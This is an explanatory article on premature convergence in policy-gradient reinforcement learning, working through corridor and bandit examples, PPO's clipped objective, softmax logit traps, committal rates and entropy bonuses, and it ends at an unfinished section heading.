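# Premature convergence in policy-gradient reinforcement learning, and regularisation toward past successful trajectories

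## What is a policy-gradient agent, and when has it converged too early?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Policy-gradient methods, a large family of reinforcement learning algorithms, represent the agent's behaviour as adjustable probabilities and shift these after each batch of experience toward actions that earned more than expected. Researchers use them to train game players, simulated robots and language models. Training often progresses quickly at first and then stalls, with the agent repeating mediocre behaviour although much better behaviour exists. Researchers usually call this failure premature convergence. Some remedies record the agent's own best episodes and pull its later behaviour back toward them.

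### A game with two corridors

*"Superstition" in the Network* (Bontrager, Khalifa et al., 2019) describes a small game, DeceptiCoins, in which the agent enters one of two paths to an exit and cannot turn back. One path has gold coins right away, while the other has more coins farther along. A simplified variant is enough to define the terms. Suppose the left corridor has two coins close to the start. The right corridor has five, but they lie beyond an empty stretch with side doors, and stepping through a side door ends the game.

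The state is a complete description of the situation: where the agent stands and which coins remain. An action is a move. Each coin gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. One play from start to exit is an episode, also called a trajectory or rollout. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

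$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Without discounting, a clean run on the left returns 2 and a clean run on the right returns 5. Suppose the left coins arrive on steps one and two and the right coins on steps four to eight. With γ = 0.9, the returns become 1.9 and about 3.0. With γ = 0.7, they become 1.7 and about 0.95, so going left is the better choice. Whether an agent has settled on an inferior policy therefore depends on the objective its designers set. The examples below don't use discounting.

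The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. In games with a finite list of moves, a neural network typically produces one score per action, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2.2 for left and 0 for right give probabilities of roughly 0.9 and 0.1.

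OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening lesson of its Spinning Up course, gives the standard definitions of three further quantities, which evaluate states and actions under a given policy. The value V(s) is the expected return if the agent starts in state s and follows the policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent starts in state s, takes action a, which need not come from the policy, and then follows the policy. The advantage is the difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

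Suppose an agent goes left nine times in ten and always collects both coins there. When it goes right, nine times in ten it goes through a side door by mistake and gets nothing. Then Q(left) = 2 and Q(right) = 0.5, so the value of the starting state is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.85. The advantage of left is +0.15 and that of right is −1.35. If the same agent made no mistakes in the right corridor, Q(right) would be 5, the value would rise to 2.3, and the advantages would change sign, to −0.3 for left and +2.7 for right. An advantage compares actions under the current policy, including the mistakes it makes later, so it can be negative for the first step of the best plan in the game.

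### The gradient, the actor and the critic

A policy-gradient method changes the network's parameters θ in the direction that most increases expected return. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved the theorem that makes this practical. Changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits, and one might expect to need the derivative of that effect as well. The theorem shows that it drops out, so the agent can estimate the gradient from states and actions it has sampled itself. In the form that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give as the most common one, the estimate is

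$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb E}_t\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,\hat A_t\right].$$

The hat on the expectation means an average over a finite batch of recorded steps. The factor ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that makes the recorded action more likely. The estimated advantage Â sets the size and sign of the step, so the update makes an action more likely if it did better than the policy's average and less likely if it did worse.

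Most modern methods estimate the advantage using a second learned function, which estimates V. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) calls the policy the actor and the learned estimate of V the critic. The simplest advantage estimate is the return that followed the action minus the critic's prediction. If the clumsy agent happens to reach all five coins and the critic predicted 1.85, the estimate for going right is +3.15. On each failed visit it is −1.85. Over one success and nine failures, the estimates average −1.35, which is the true advantage.

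PPO usually uses a smoother estimate, called generalised advantage estimation. It starts with the one-step prediction error, δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state), and adds the errors from later steps, each multiplied by γλ once for every step of delay, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. A reward therefore raises the estimated advantage of the actions before it, with a smaller increase for earlier actions.

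Sutton and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, a method of this kind converges to a locally optimal policy. No small change improves such a policy, but a very different one might be better, so the agent is not guaranteed to get the five coins.

### What PPO maximises

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, is the actor-critic method that recurs most often in this literature. It wants several gradient steps out of each batch, and that creates a problem: after the first step, the policy undergoing the update is no longer the one that collected the data. PPO keeps track of the mismatch through a ratio called the importance weight, ρ_t. To get it, PPO takes the probability that the policy under update, π_θ, gives to the recorded action and divides it by the probability that the data-collecting policy, π_old, gave to the same action. The ratio equals 1 before the first step.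 PPO's central objective is

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \hat{\mathbb E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right].$$

The term ρÂ rewards the policy for moving probability toward actions with positive advantage. The clipped term is the same product with the ratio ρ kept between 1 − ε and 1 + ε; Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2. The objective uses the smaller of the two terms, so it stops increasing once the ratio leaves this range in the favourable direction.

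In the lucky five-coin episode, the old policy gave "right" a probability of 0.10 and the advantage estimate was 3.15. Suppose a few gradient steps raise the probability to 0.15. The ratio is then 1.5, so the unclipped term is 4.73 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 3.15 = 3.78. The minimum is 3.78, and it stays there for any probability from 0.12 upward, so this sample no longer contributes a gradient. Clipping doesn't remove the gradient when the steps have made an action with a negative advantage more likely. If they had raised the probability of "right" to 0.15 on a failed visit, with an advantage of −1.85, the minimum would be the unclipped −2.78, and the full gradient would remain to lower the probability again.

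According to OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* page, clipping removes the incentive to move the policy outside the band, but a large step can still take it well outside. Roughly, though, one batch can multiply an action's probability by 1.2. That is slow but tolerable for an action with probability 0.10. An action at 0.001 would need about 35 such increases to reach 0.5, each from a new batch in which the action was sampled and led to a good result.

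The full objective has two more parts:

$$L = \hat{\mathbb E}_t\left[L_t^{\text{CLIP}} - c_1\,(V_\theta(s_t)-V_t^{\text{target}})^2 + c_2\,H(\pi_\theta(\cdot|s_t))\right].$$

The squared error trains the critic. H is the policy entropy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), and c₁ and c₂ are weights that the experimenter picks. With two actions, entropy is 0.69 when both are equally likely, 0.33 when their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.06 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. The entropy bonus therefore favours policies that spread probability across actions. Mnih and colleagues added it to their actor-critic method to discourage "premature convergence to suboptimal deterministic policies", and they credit the idea to work from 1991.

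### Why a rare success fades

PPO collects a batch of data by running the current policy in several copies of the environment. It estimates advantages, makes a few training passes over the batch, then discards it and collects a new one. Methods that learn only from data collected by the current policy are called on-policy. OpenAI's *Algorithms* page explains that these methods don't reuse old data because the gradient formula holds for data from the current policy, and that they trade sample efficiency for stability.

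This is a problem when successes are rare. The clumsy agent goes right one time in ten and succeeds on one in ten of those attempts, so about one episode in a hundred ends with five coins. About 60 per cent of 50-episode batches contain no such episode. When one does appear, it affects only the updates on its own batch. The resulting change to the network persists for a while, but the next batch probably contains only failures on the right, and its updates reduce the probability of going right. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2026) starts from this problem: the agent has no direct mechanism for reinforcing a rare high-return episode beyond the noisy advantage signal of the moment.

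Keeping the old batch and correcting it with importance weights does not obviously help, because the weights are small for behaviour the agent has abandoned. If the agent once gave an action a probability of 0.5 and now gives it 0.005, the weight is 0.01, so the old success counts for a hundredth as much as before.

### Plateau, entropy collapse and premature convergence

Papers on stalled training often conflate plateaus, entropy collapse and premature convergence. A plateau is a stretch of training in which the average return stops rising, whatever the cause. Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in policy entropy toward zero early in training. Premature convergence means that the policy has settled on one behaviour although a better one is available. Small changes to the corridor game show how the three differ.

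If each corridor holds five coins that are easy to reach, an agent that picks a corridor at random and always collects every coin has a flat return of 5. This is a plateau without premature convergence, because the agent's choice at the start has the highest possible entropy and no policy would get a higher return. Plateaus can also be temporary. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, analyse learning that passes through a series of them. The policy may also keep changing during a plateau. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, describe policies that change too much at each update and keep moving around a good solution without reaching it.

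For entropy collapse alone, stretch the right corridor to 100 steps, each with one safe move and one that ends the game, and put the five coins at the end. A policy that picks the safe move with probability 0.99 has an entropy of only 0.06 per step, yet it gets through just 37 per cent of the time. Raise the probability to 0.999 and it gets through 90 per cent of the time. The average return climbs from 1.8 to 4.5 after the entropy has all but vanished, and the agent is heading for the best behaviour there is. Low entropy is often where training ought to end up, since a fully observed environment always has an optimal policy that picks its actions deterministically. (Sutton and colleagues stress that the best policy is often random, but that applies when the agent cannot tell some states apart or its network cannot represent the ideal policy.)

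An agent can converge prematurely even while its entropy and return curves look healthy. If the left corridor in the original game forked into many branches that all led past the same two coins, an agent could cut its probability of ever going right to one in a million while still choosing among the branches at random. Its average entropy would stay high, and its return might even rise from 1.8 toward 2 as it learned to stop bumping into walls, but it would almost never reach the five coins. It could still escape, because softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, but Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, note that escape from such a corner can be exponentially slow.

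Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction for language models in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are but not whether they are good, so a high-entropy policy can be useless and a low-entropy one can be confidently correct. They also distinguish natural convergence, where no better solution was within reach, from premature convergence, where a different algorithm could have reached a better one.

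By that definition, the return and entropy in a training log can't establish premature convergence on their own, because the definition compares the agent's behaviour with better behaviour it isn't showing. The evidence has to come from outside the run, such as a known best score, a human player's results, or another algorithm that got further. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang et al., 2026), which trains research agents, uses a practical stand-in and declares a collapse only when a sustained fall in entropy coincides with a plateau in reward. This test doesn't flag a policy that is growing more confident while it still improves, but it would flag an agent that had mastered its task.

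### Rewards that mislead, and two ways to respond

This failure is more likely when reward is sparse or deceptive. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes reward as sparse when it is zero for almost all states and actions, so that the agent gets feedback only on the rare occasions when it reaches some unknown goal. The game's reward would be sparse without the two left-hand coins, but with them it is deceptive, because the early coins lead the agent away from the best policy. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that searches a disaster area for survivors. The reward is sparse because there are few survivors. If the robot is also penalised for damage to itself, a sensible-looking precaution, it may learn not to explore at all, because early exploration brings far more damage than survivors.

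One response is a novelty bonus, which is extra reward for visiting states the agent has seldom seen. It could draw the agent down the right corridor before the agent has found any coin there. The bonus runs out as states become familiar. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that an agent can use it up on the way to a promising region, wander off, and then have no incentive to return.

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning that raises the probability of recorded actions in recorded states by minimising the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs. Its gradient step is the policy-gradient formula with every advantage set to 1, so it reinforces good and bad actions alike, and its results depend entirely on the choice of recordings. These traditionally come from a human demonstrator, but self-imitation uses the agent's own past successes. The one lucky five-coin episode can then keep shaping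 the policy long after PPO would have discarded it, though the agent must have found those coins at least once.

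## Why can following the gradient trap a policy on an inferior action?

The agent in the corridor game loses its rare successes partly because it learns from small random batches. But even with exact gradients, a policy could drift toward an inferior action and stay there for thousands of updates, because under softmax an action's logit changes at a rate proportional to the action's current probability.

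The smallest setting that shows the effect is a bandit, a problem with a single state. The agent repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms, and gets a reward immediately. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, studied a bandit with three arms, in which the best arm always pays 1, the runner-up 0.9 and the worst arm 0.1.

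### The speed of a logit

The expected reward is J = Σ π(i)r(i). Raising the logit θ(a) of one arm increases that arm's probability and takes a share from every other arm:

$$\frac{\partial \pi(i)}{\partial \theta(a)} = \pi(i)\left(\mathbb 1[i=a]-\pi(a)\right),$$

where the bracketed indicator is 1 if i and a are the same arm and 0 otherwise. Putting this into the derivative of J gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta(a)} = \pi(a)\,r(a) - \pi(a)\sum_i \pi(i)\,r(i) = \pi(a)\left(r(a)-J\right) = \pi(a)\,A(a).$$

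The last step holds because J is the value of the only state, so r(a) − J is the advantage. (With many states, the formula gains a factor for how often the agent visits the state.) For a good action that the policy rarely takes, the formula therefore multiplies a large A(a) by a tiny π(a).

Suppose training starts from probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, so that the worst arm dominates. The mean reward is 0.149.

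| Arm | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Logit speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.01 | 0.851 | 0.0085 |
| Runner-up | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.751 | 0.0376 |
| Worst | 0.1 | 0.94 | −0.049 | −0.0461 |

The best arm has the largest advantage, but the runner-up's logit rises more than four times as fast.

Under these equations, both good arms at first gain probability from the worst one, and the best arm's probability rises from 1 per cent to about 3. The runner-up's rises much faster, and by the time it holds nearly all the probability, the best arm has dropped back to roughly 0.4 per cent. The best arm's advantage is then only about 0.1, so its logit rises at a rate of 0.0004. With a step size of 0.4, each update adds less than 0.0002.

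Mei, Xiao and colleagues counted more than 7,000 updates before the policy escaped, and Mei and Osband report the same figure. When the first two probabilities are swapped, so that training starts from (0.05, 0.01, 0.94), the policy gets close to the optimum within 100 updates.

The policy does escape eventually, but it can take so long that an experimenter would probably give up on the run as stuck. Mei, Xiao and colleagues proved that with exact gradients, the shortfall in expected reward after t updates is at most 5/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability of choosing the best arm during training. From a uniform start with three arms, c is at least 1/3, so the bound is 45/t. In the slow run, c is about 0.004 and the bound is roughly 300,000/t, which doesn't constrain the shortfall until t reaches the hundreds of thousands.

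### Bad alternatives protect a mediocre one

A policy is near a corner when it gives almost all its probability to one arm. The second-best arm's corner is not always unstable, even though a better arm exists. Its stability depends on how much probability the worst arm still has.

A policy that picks the runner-up with probability 0.94 and the best and worst arms with probability 0.03 each has a mean reward of 0.879. The occasional pulls of the worst arm bring the mean below the runner-up's reward of 0.9, so the runner-up has a positive advantage of 0.021. The best arm's advantage is 0.121, almost six times as large. But each logit rises at a rate equal to the arm's advantage times its probability, so the runner-up's logit rises at 0.0197 and the best arm's at only 0.0036. Mei and Osband call this self-trapping.

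The boundary of the trap follows from the same arithmetic. Near this corner the runner-up's probability is close to 1, so its logit speed is about equal to its advantage, which is roughly 0.8π(worst) − 0.1π(best). The best arm's speed is about 0.1π(best). The best arm gains on the runner-up only if 0.2π(best) exceeds 0.8π(worst), so it must be at least four times as likely as the worst arm. For general rewards r₁ > r₂ > r₃ the condition is

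$$\frac{\pi(\text{best})}{\pi(\text{worst})} \ge \frac{r_2-r_3}{2\,(r_1-r_2)}.$$

Policies near the corner that violate this condition make up what Mei and Osband call the bad region. The region grows as the rewards of the two good arms get closer. If the runner-up paid 0.99 instead of 0.9, the best arm would need to be about 45 times as likely as the worst one to meet the condition.

### Gating by advantage and surprise

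If pulls of bad arms cause the trap, an obvious remedy is to discount them. The method that Mei and Osband analyse, Delightful Policy Gradient, multiplies each action's term in the gradient by a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w(a) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{A(a)\cdot(-\log \pi(a))}{T}\right).$$

Here σ is the logistic function, T is a temperature that the experimenter sets, and −log π(a) is the action's surprisal, which is large for rare actions. The weight is near 1 for rare good actions and near 0 for rare bad ones.

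For the policy (0.03, 0.94, 0.03) and T = 1, the weights are 0.60 for the best arm, 0.50 for the runner-up and 0.06 for the worst arm. The best arm's logit now rises at 0.0019, more slowly than under the ordinary gradient, but the runner-up's falls very slightly, so the best arm starts to catch up. The gate needs surprisal because the advantage alone would give the worst arm a weight of about 0.31 however rare it became, and the worst arm's influence would then shrink no faster than the best arm's.

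In the limit of zero temperature the gate discards every action with a negative advantage. For that case Mei and Osband proved a bound on the time an exact, continuous version of the method needs to bring the best arm level with the corner arm, or else to leave the neighbourhood of the corner:

$$t \le \frac{4K}{\Delta\,\varepsilon_0}\,\log\frac{\pi_0(\text{corner})}{\pi_0(\text{best})}.$$

K is the number of arms, Δ is the reward gap between the best arm and the corner arm, and ε₀ is the total probability that the initial policy gives to arms other than the corner arm. The bound is logarithmic in the initial probability ratio, but ε₀ is also in the denominator, so starting ten times closer to the corner increases the bound at least tenfold. The proof also assumes that the best arm has at least 1/K of the probability outside the corner. The start (0.01, 0.05, 0.94) violates this assumption,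 since 0.01 is less than a third of 0.06. The evidence for that start is a simulation in which the gated method escaped far sooner than the ordinary gradient.

A second simulation started the policy with nearly all its probability on the second-best arm and varied the gap between the two good arms from 0.5 down to 0.01. As the gap shrank, the ordinary gradient's escape time grew faster than 1/gap, while the gated method's grew roughly in proportion to 1/gap.

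All of this assumes that each state has its own logits. In a neural network, one parameter affects many states, and Mei and Osband give an example in which this makes their gate harmful. An agent lands in one of two states with equal probability, and a single parameter sets its probability p of taking a certain action in both. The reward for taking the action is +10 in one state and −100 in the other, and the reward for refusing is 0. The expected reward is −45p, so the agent should never take the action, and the ordinary gradient drives p to 0. The zero-temperature gate discards the −100 outcomes because their advantage is negative. In the bad state, this leaves only the small positive advantage of refusing, which is too weak to offset the +10 and drive p to 0. The two effects balance at p = 1/11, where the agent loses about 4 points per episode on average.

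The example has a single parameter and rewards chosen to conflict. Mei and Osband also tested a small network on handwritten digits, treating the ten possible labels as arms. They first trained it to give one wrong label to every image, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then let it learn from reward for another 10,000. Longer pretraining left the ordinary gradient with more errors, while the gated method's error rate stayed flat across pretraining lengths. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves that the ordinary softmax gradient still converges to the best arm under a simple form of parameter sharing, in which logits are linear functions of common features, provided the features meet certain conditions.

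### Long chains of decisions

In the three-armed bandit, if the policy starts uniform and gradients are exact, the best arm's probability only goes up. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) showed that sensible initialisation does not solve the problem when decisions come in sequence.

They constructed a problem with at most three actions per state and gave the agent every advantage: exact gradients, a uniform initial policy, and episodes that start in every state with equal probability. The ordinary softmax gradient with step size η still needs at least

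$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates to bring the average shortfall in value down to 0.07, where rewards lie between −1 and 1. |S| is the number of states and c₁ and c₂ are fixed constants. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps over which discounted rewards still matter. It sits in an exponent of an exponent, so the bound grows faster than exponentially with the planning horizon.

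The construction is a chain of key states, each linked to many auxiliary ones. In each key state, the right action's advantage turns positive only after the policy has improved in earlier states of the chain. Until then the gradient lowers the action's probability, which becomes so small that the action's logit hardly moves even once the advantage is positive. Each key state takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time needed by the state two places before it. Leaving constants aside, if one key state took 1,000 updates, the state two places later would take about 32,000, the state four places later 5.6 million and the state six places later 13 billion.

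The researchers designed this worst case to be hard. The result holds only for discount factors above a threshold (0.96 in the stated theorem) and very large numbers of states, and because its constants are unspecified, it cannot be used to predict the training time of any particular game. It does show that exact gradients and a neutral start are not always enough.

### Fast learners can commit too early

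Natural policy gradient, an older alternative, avoids the factor π(a) by measuring the size of a step by how much the action probabilities change instead of how much the parameters change. In a softmax bandit with exact gradients, each logit then moves at a rate equal to its arm's reward. With a step size of 0.4, the best arm's logit gains 0.04 on the runner-up's at every update, however rarely the policy chooses the best arm. Starting from the same policy that kept the ordinary gradient stuck for more than 7,000 updates, the best arm overtakes the runner-up in about 40.

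Trouble can arise when the agent has to estimate rewards from the arms it has drawn. The standard estimate divides the observed reward by the probability of the drawn arm and sets the estimates for all other arms to zero. This is correct on average but can be badly wrong in a single run. Take two arms with rewards of 1 and 0.9, a uniform initial policy and a step size of 1, and suppose the agent first draws the inferior arm. That arm's logit rises by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.86. A second draw raises it to 0.95, a third to 0.98 and a fourth to 0.99. The probability that the agent always draws the inferior arm, and so never tries the better one, is the infinite product 0.5 × 0.86 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 × …, or about 0.39.

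Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, built a general measure from this thought experiment. Force an algorithm to draw arm a at every step and record how fast 1 − π(a) falls. The committal rate is the largest power of 1/t that this decline keeps up with:

$$\kappa(a) = \sup\left\{\alpha \ge 0 : \limsup_{t\to\infty}\, t^{\alpha}\left[1-\pi_t(a)\right] < \infty\right\}.$$

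The ordinary softmax gradient has a committal rate of 1. The probability left for other arms shrinks like 1/t, and because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent is certain to draw another arm eventually. For the sampled natural gradient, this probability shrinks exponentially, so the committal rate is infinite. Mei, Dai and colleagues proved that an algorithm is guaranteed to reach the optimum only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every inferior action. The condition isn't sufficient, since an algorithm that never changes its policy has a rate of 0 but learns nothing.

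Speed and certainty therefore conflict. To approach the best policy faster than 1/t, an algorithm must commit to the best action at a rate above 1. If it cannot tell good actions from bad ones in advance, it will commit to some inferior action just as readily. The theorem is that an on-policy algorithm of this uninformed kind can have at most one of two properties:

- it converges to the optimal policy with probability 1, in which case it does so no faster than O(1/t);
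- it converges to a deterministic policy faster than O(1/t) with some positive probability, in which case it also has a positive probability of missing the optimum.

"Uninformed" here means that the committal rate for the best action equals the rate for at least one inferior action. The proof also assumes that drawing the best action every time makes it at least as probable as any other sequence of draws would.

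Natural gradient is both fast and certain to succeed if the algorithm subtracts a baseline that lies between the best and second-best rewards. Every draw of an inferior arm then lowers that arm's probability, and every draw of the best arm raises it. But choosing the baseline requires knowing where the best reward lies, which is what the agent is trying to learn. Without that knowledge, one can instead run the fast algorithm several times and keep the best result. If each run failed independently with probability 0.4, five runs would all fail about 1 per cent of the time.

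### How much of this carries over to PPO

PPO derives from the natural gradient through Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which takes natural-gradient steps under a limit on how far the policy may move. *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (Markowitz and Staley, 2023) describes PPO as a simpler alternative to TRPO that uses clipping in place of the limit. Based on PPO's link to the natural gradient, Mei, Dai and colleagues argue that the familiar need to train PPO with several random seeds is an unavoidable consequence of its speed.

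That goes further than the theorem, which does not cover clipping or a learned critic. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) gives more direct evidence that PPO can get stuck on an inferior action, and a reason to doubt that it simply inherits the problem from earlier policy-gradient methods. The experiment used a bandit with 100 actions. Half gave no reward, one gave an average reward of 1, and the rest gave about 0.5. Standard PPO settled on a mediocre action in around half of the runs. When a batch contains no draw of the best action, the mediocre ones look good compared with those that give no reward, and each update can raise their probability by up to the clipping limit. After several such batches, the agent is unlikely to draw the best action. Cutting the learning rate to a hundredth of its original value still left 15 per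 cent of runs stuck.

Hsu and colleagues then replaced clipping with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new action probabilities have moved from the old ones. This version of PPO is approximately a natural gradient method, so by the committal-rate argument it should be the riskier one. It reliably found the best action with up to 100 actions. With 1,000 actions it succeeded in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with fewer than 10 per cent for clipping. The theory explains why a fast on-policy method can fail, but it evidently doesn't predict which variants of PPO will do better.

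The committal-rate results also assume that each arm always gives the same reward, which Mei, Dai and colleagues call a significant limitation. The results are also restricted to one state. This matters less for the negative results, since a bandit is a special case of a larger problem and a failure there is a failure of the general method. It matters more for the positive results about ordinary gradients, which may not carry over to problems with more states, as the chain of Li and colleagues shows.

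Noisy rewards can also lock a policy onto an inferior arm, even from a uniform start. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, considers a best arm, a runner-up that is almost as good, and many arms that are far worse. As the bad arms lose probability, the two good arms gain it, but chance fluctuations favour one of them, and its lead compounds until it has nearly all the probability. In a continuous-time model, Lattimore proved that the reward lost to wrong choices then grows in proportion to the length of training, unless the step size is no larger than about the square of the gap between the two good arms. For a gap of 0.1, that limit is on the order of 0.01. The proof requires the number of arms to grow with the logarithm of the training time, and Lattimore doubts that three would be enough.

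In a companion paper, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), Lattimore showed that steps of roughly this small size keep the losses low with ordinary discrete updates. Larger steps don't make the failure permanent. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the ordinary softmax gradient finds the best arm with probability 1 at any constant step size, but it doesn't bound how long this takes.

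### What an entropy bonus adds

The usual defence against early commitment is the entropy bonus in PPO's objective. With weight α, the objective in a bandit becomes J + αH. Differentiating H = −Σ π(i) log π(i) by the same rule as before gives the bonus's push on each logit:

$$\alpha\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial\theta(a)} = -\alpha\,\pi(a)\left(\log\pi(a)+H\right).$$

The push is positive for arms whose surprisal exceeds the entropy, which is the average surprisal, and negative for the others. It also has the factor π(a) in front. As an arm becomes rarer, the bracket grows only logarithmically while the factor shrinks in proportion, so the push fades to nothing. (Cloning a recorded pull of the arm pushes its logit by 1 − π(a), which does not fade.)

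At the starting policy (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), the entropy is 0.25. With α = 0.1, which is strong for rewards of this size, the entropy bonus adds 0.0044 to the best arm's speed and 0.0137 to the runner-up's. Including the reward gradient, the speeds are 0.013 and 0.051, so the runner-up still rises about four times as fast. The bonus favours rare arms over common ones, whatever their reward.

The entropy bonus is more useful later, when the best arm's probability is down to 0.4 per cent and the runner-up has almost all the rest. The bonus then raises the best arm's logit with a gradient of about 0.002, five times the reward's, and lowers the runner-up's logit. If the best arm's probability had already fallen to one in a million, the same bonus would give a gradient of only about 0.0000014. An entropy bonus can therefore stop a policy from becoming almost completely deterministic, but it does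 little for a policy that already is.

The entropy bonus also biases the policy that training aims for. The combined gradient is zero when r(a) − α log π(a) is the same for every arm, which means π(a) is proportional to exp(r(a)/α). For α = 0.1, this gives probabilities of about 0.73 for the best arm, 0.27 for the runner-up and 0.0001 for the third, so the policy that is optimal under the bonus earns 0.973 instead of 1. Reducing α to 0.01 makes the bias negligible but also makes the bonus's gradient ten times weaker. In long tasks the bias can reduce the return much more, because small amounts of randomness add up, as in the 100-step corridor with a fatal side door at every step.

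Mei, Xiao and colleagues proved that with the bonus and exact gradients, a policy approaches this biased target exponentially fast, whereas ordinary softmax policy gradient converges no faster than 1/t. But the exponent depends on the probability of the least likely action. In the three-armed bandit with α = 0.1, that probability is about 0.00009 at the target. With a step size of 0.4, the improvement guaranteed by the theorem is less than eight parts in a million per update.

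They also examined two ways of removing the bias. One is to train with the bonus until the best arm is the most likely and then switch it off, but their bound on the length of the first stage grows like exp(1/α), which is about 22,000 at α = 0.1. The other is to reduce α gradually, but the schedule depends on the gap between the two best arms, which the agent doesn't know, and their proof for this version is incomplete. They add that an entropy bonus doesn't depend on how uncertain the agent is about each arm, so an arm it has pulled a thousand times gets the same bonus as an equally probable arm it has never pulled.

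### Entropy and the shape of the objective

The entropy bonus may help by changing the objective itself, apart from any effect on exploration. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* by computing the exact gradient, without sampling, on a 5 by 5 grid with a smaller reward in one corner and a larger one in another. About a quarter of random initial policies ended up going to the smaller reward. When they added an entropy bonus and reduced it during training, none did. An agent with exact gradients has no need to discover anything, so exploration can't explain the improvement.

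To see how, they moved a trained policy's parameters forward and backward along many random directions and recorded how the objective changed. Around the inferior solution, the objective was almost perfectly flat, and none of the sampled directions increased it. With the entropy bonus, many did. A valley of poor policies separated the inferior solution from the good one, and making the policy more random turned parts of that valley into a slope. The policy may not have been permanently trapped, since a finite run can't distinguish a true dead end from an extremely slow escape. The convergence guarantee of Mei, Xiao and colleagues doesn't apply here because it requires that episodes can start in any state, and the agent always began in the same square.

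Ahmed and colleagues also tested three simulated walking robots, whose policies draw each movement from a bell curve. They set the width of the curve directly instead of rewarding the policy for a wider one. On two of the robots, Hopper and Walker2d, wider curves produced final policies with two to eight times the return that narrow ones did. The objective's curvature also fluctuated less during training, and the best learning rate was ten times higher for a width of 1 than for a width of 0.1. On the third robot, HalfCheetah, all widths gave similar final returns and the shape of the objective barely changed. With five random seeds per setting, they claim only the qualitative pattern and stress that it depends on the environment. Hopper and HalfCheetah have similar mechanics, and no obvious feature of the tasks predicts the difference.

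Markowitz and Staley raised entropy in a different way. They changed PPO's clipped objective so that, after the first step on each batch, updates move the policy less toward actions with positive advantages and more strongly away from those with negative ones. On simulated robots, the modified method kept policy entropy higher than PPO did throughout training and achieved higher returns. They attribute the gain to better exploration, but the change also altered the size of nearly every update, so the experiment can't show that the extra entropy caused the gain.

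## When a real agent stops improving, is lost exploration the cause?

Researchers can compute exact gradients for bandits and small grids, which lets them see why a policy gets stuck. A flat learning curve from an Atari game comes with no such explanation. Researchers have proposed four main causes:

- The agent explores too little, so better behaviour never appears in its data.
- Better behaviour does appear, but the agent doesn't learn to repeat it.
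- Each update changes the policy by more than a noisy batch of data can justify.
- The neural network has lost much of its ability to learn anything new.

These causes overlap. An agent could fail to repeat its good episodes because of oversized updates, a damaged network, or the softmax trap, in which the policy samples a better action but hardly reinforces it.

### Too little exploration

The Atari game Assault offers a fairly clear case. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained Double DQN, which learns action values instead of an explicit policy, on the game in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, and its score stopped rising. At around 2,800 points, the game enters a phase that requires an action the agent has not needed before. Giving the network fresh weights to train made no difference, so its ability to learn was probably not the obstacle.

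A fall in entropy before the plateau is weaker evidence. *Long Live The Balance* (2026) describes a language model, Qwen3-8B-Base, whose entropy dropped early in training before its accuracy levelled off. The training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question, so a question is useful only if its answers earn different rewards. The share of useful questions fell sharply. An entropy bonus and a looser upper clipping limit both kept entropy higher, but the added randomness did not amount to useful exploration, as the share of useful questions kept falling and accuracy did not improve.

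### Good episodes the agent doesn't repeat

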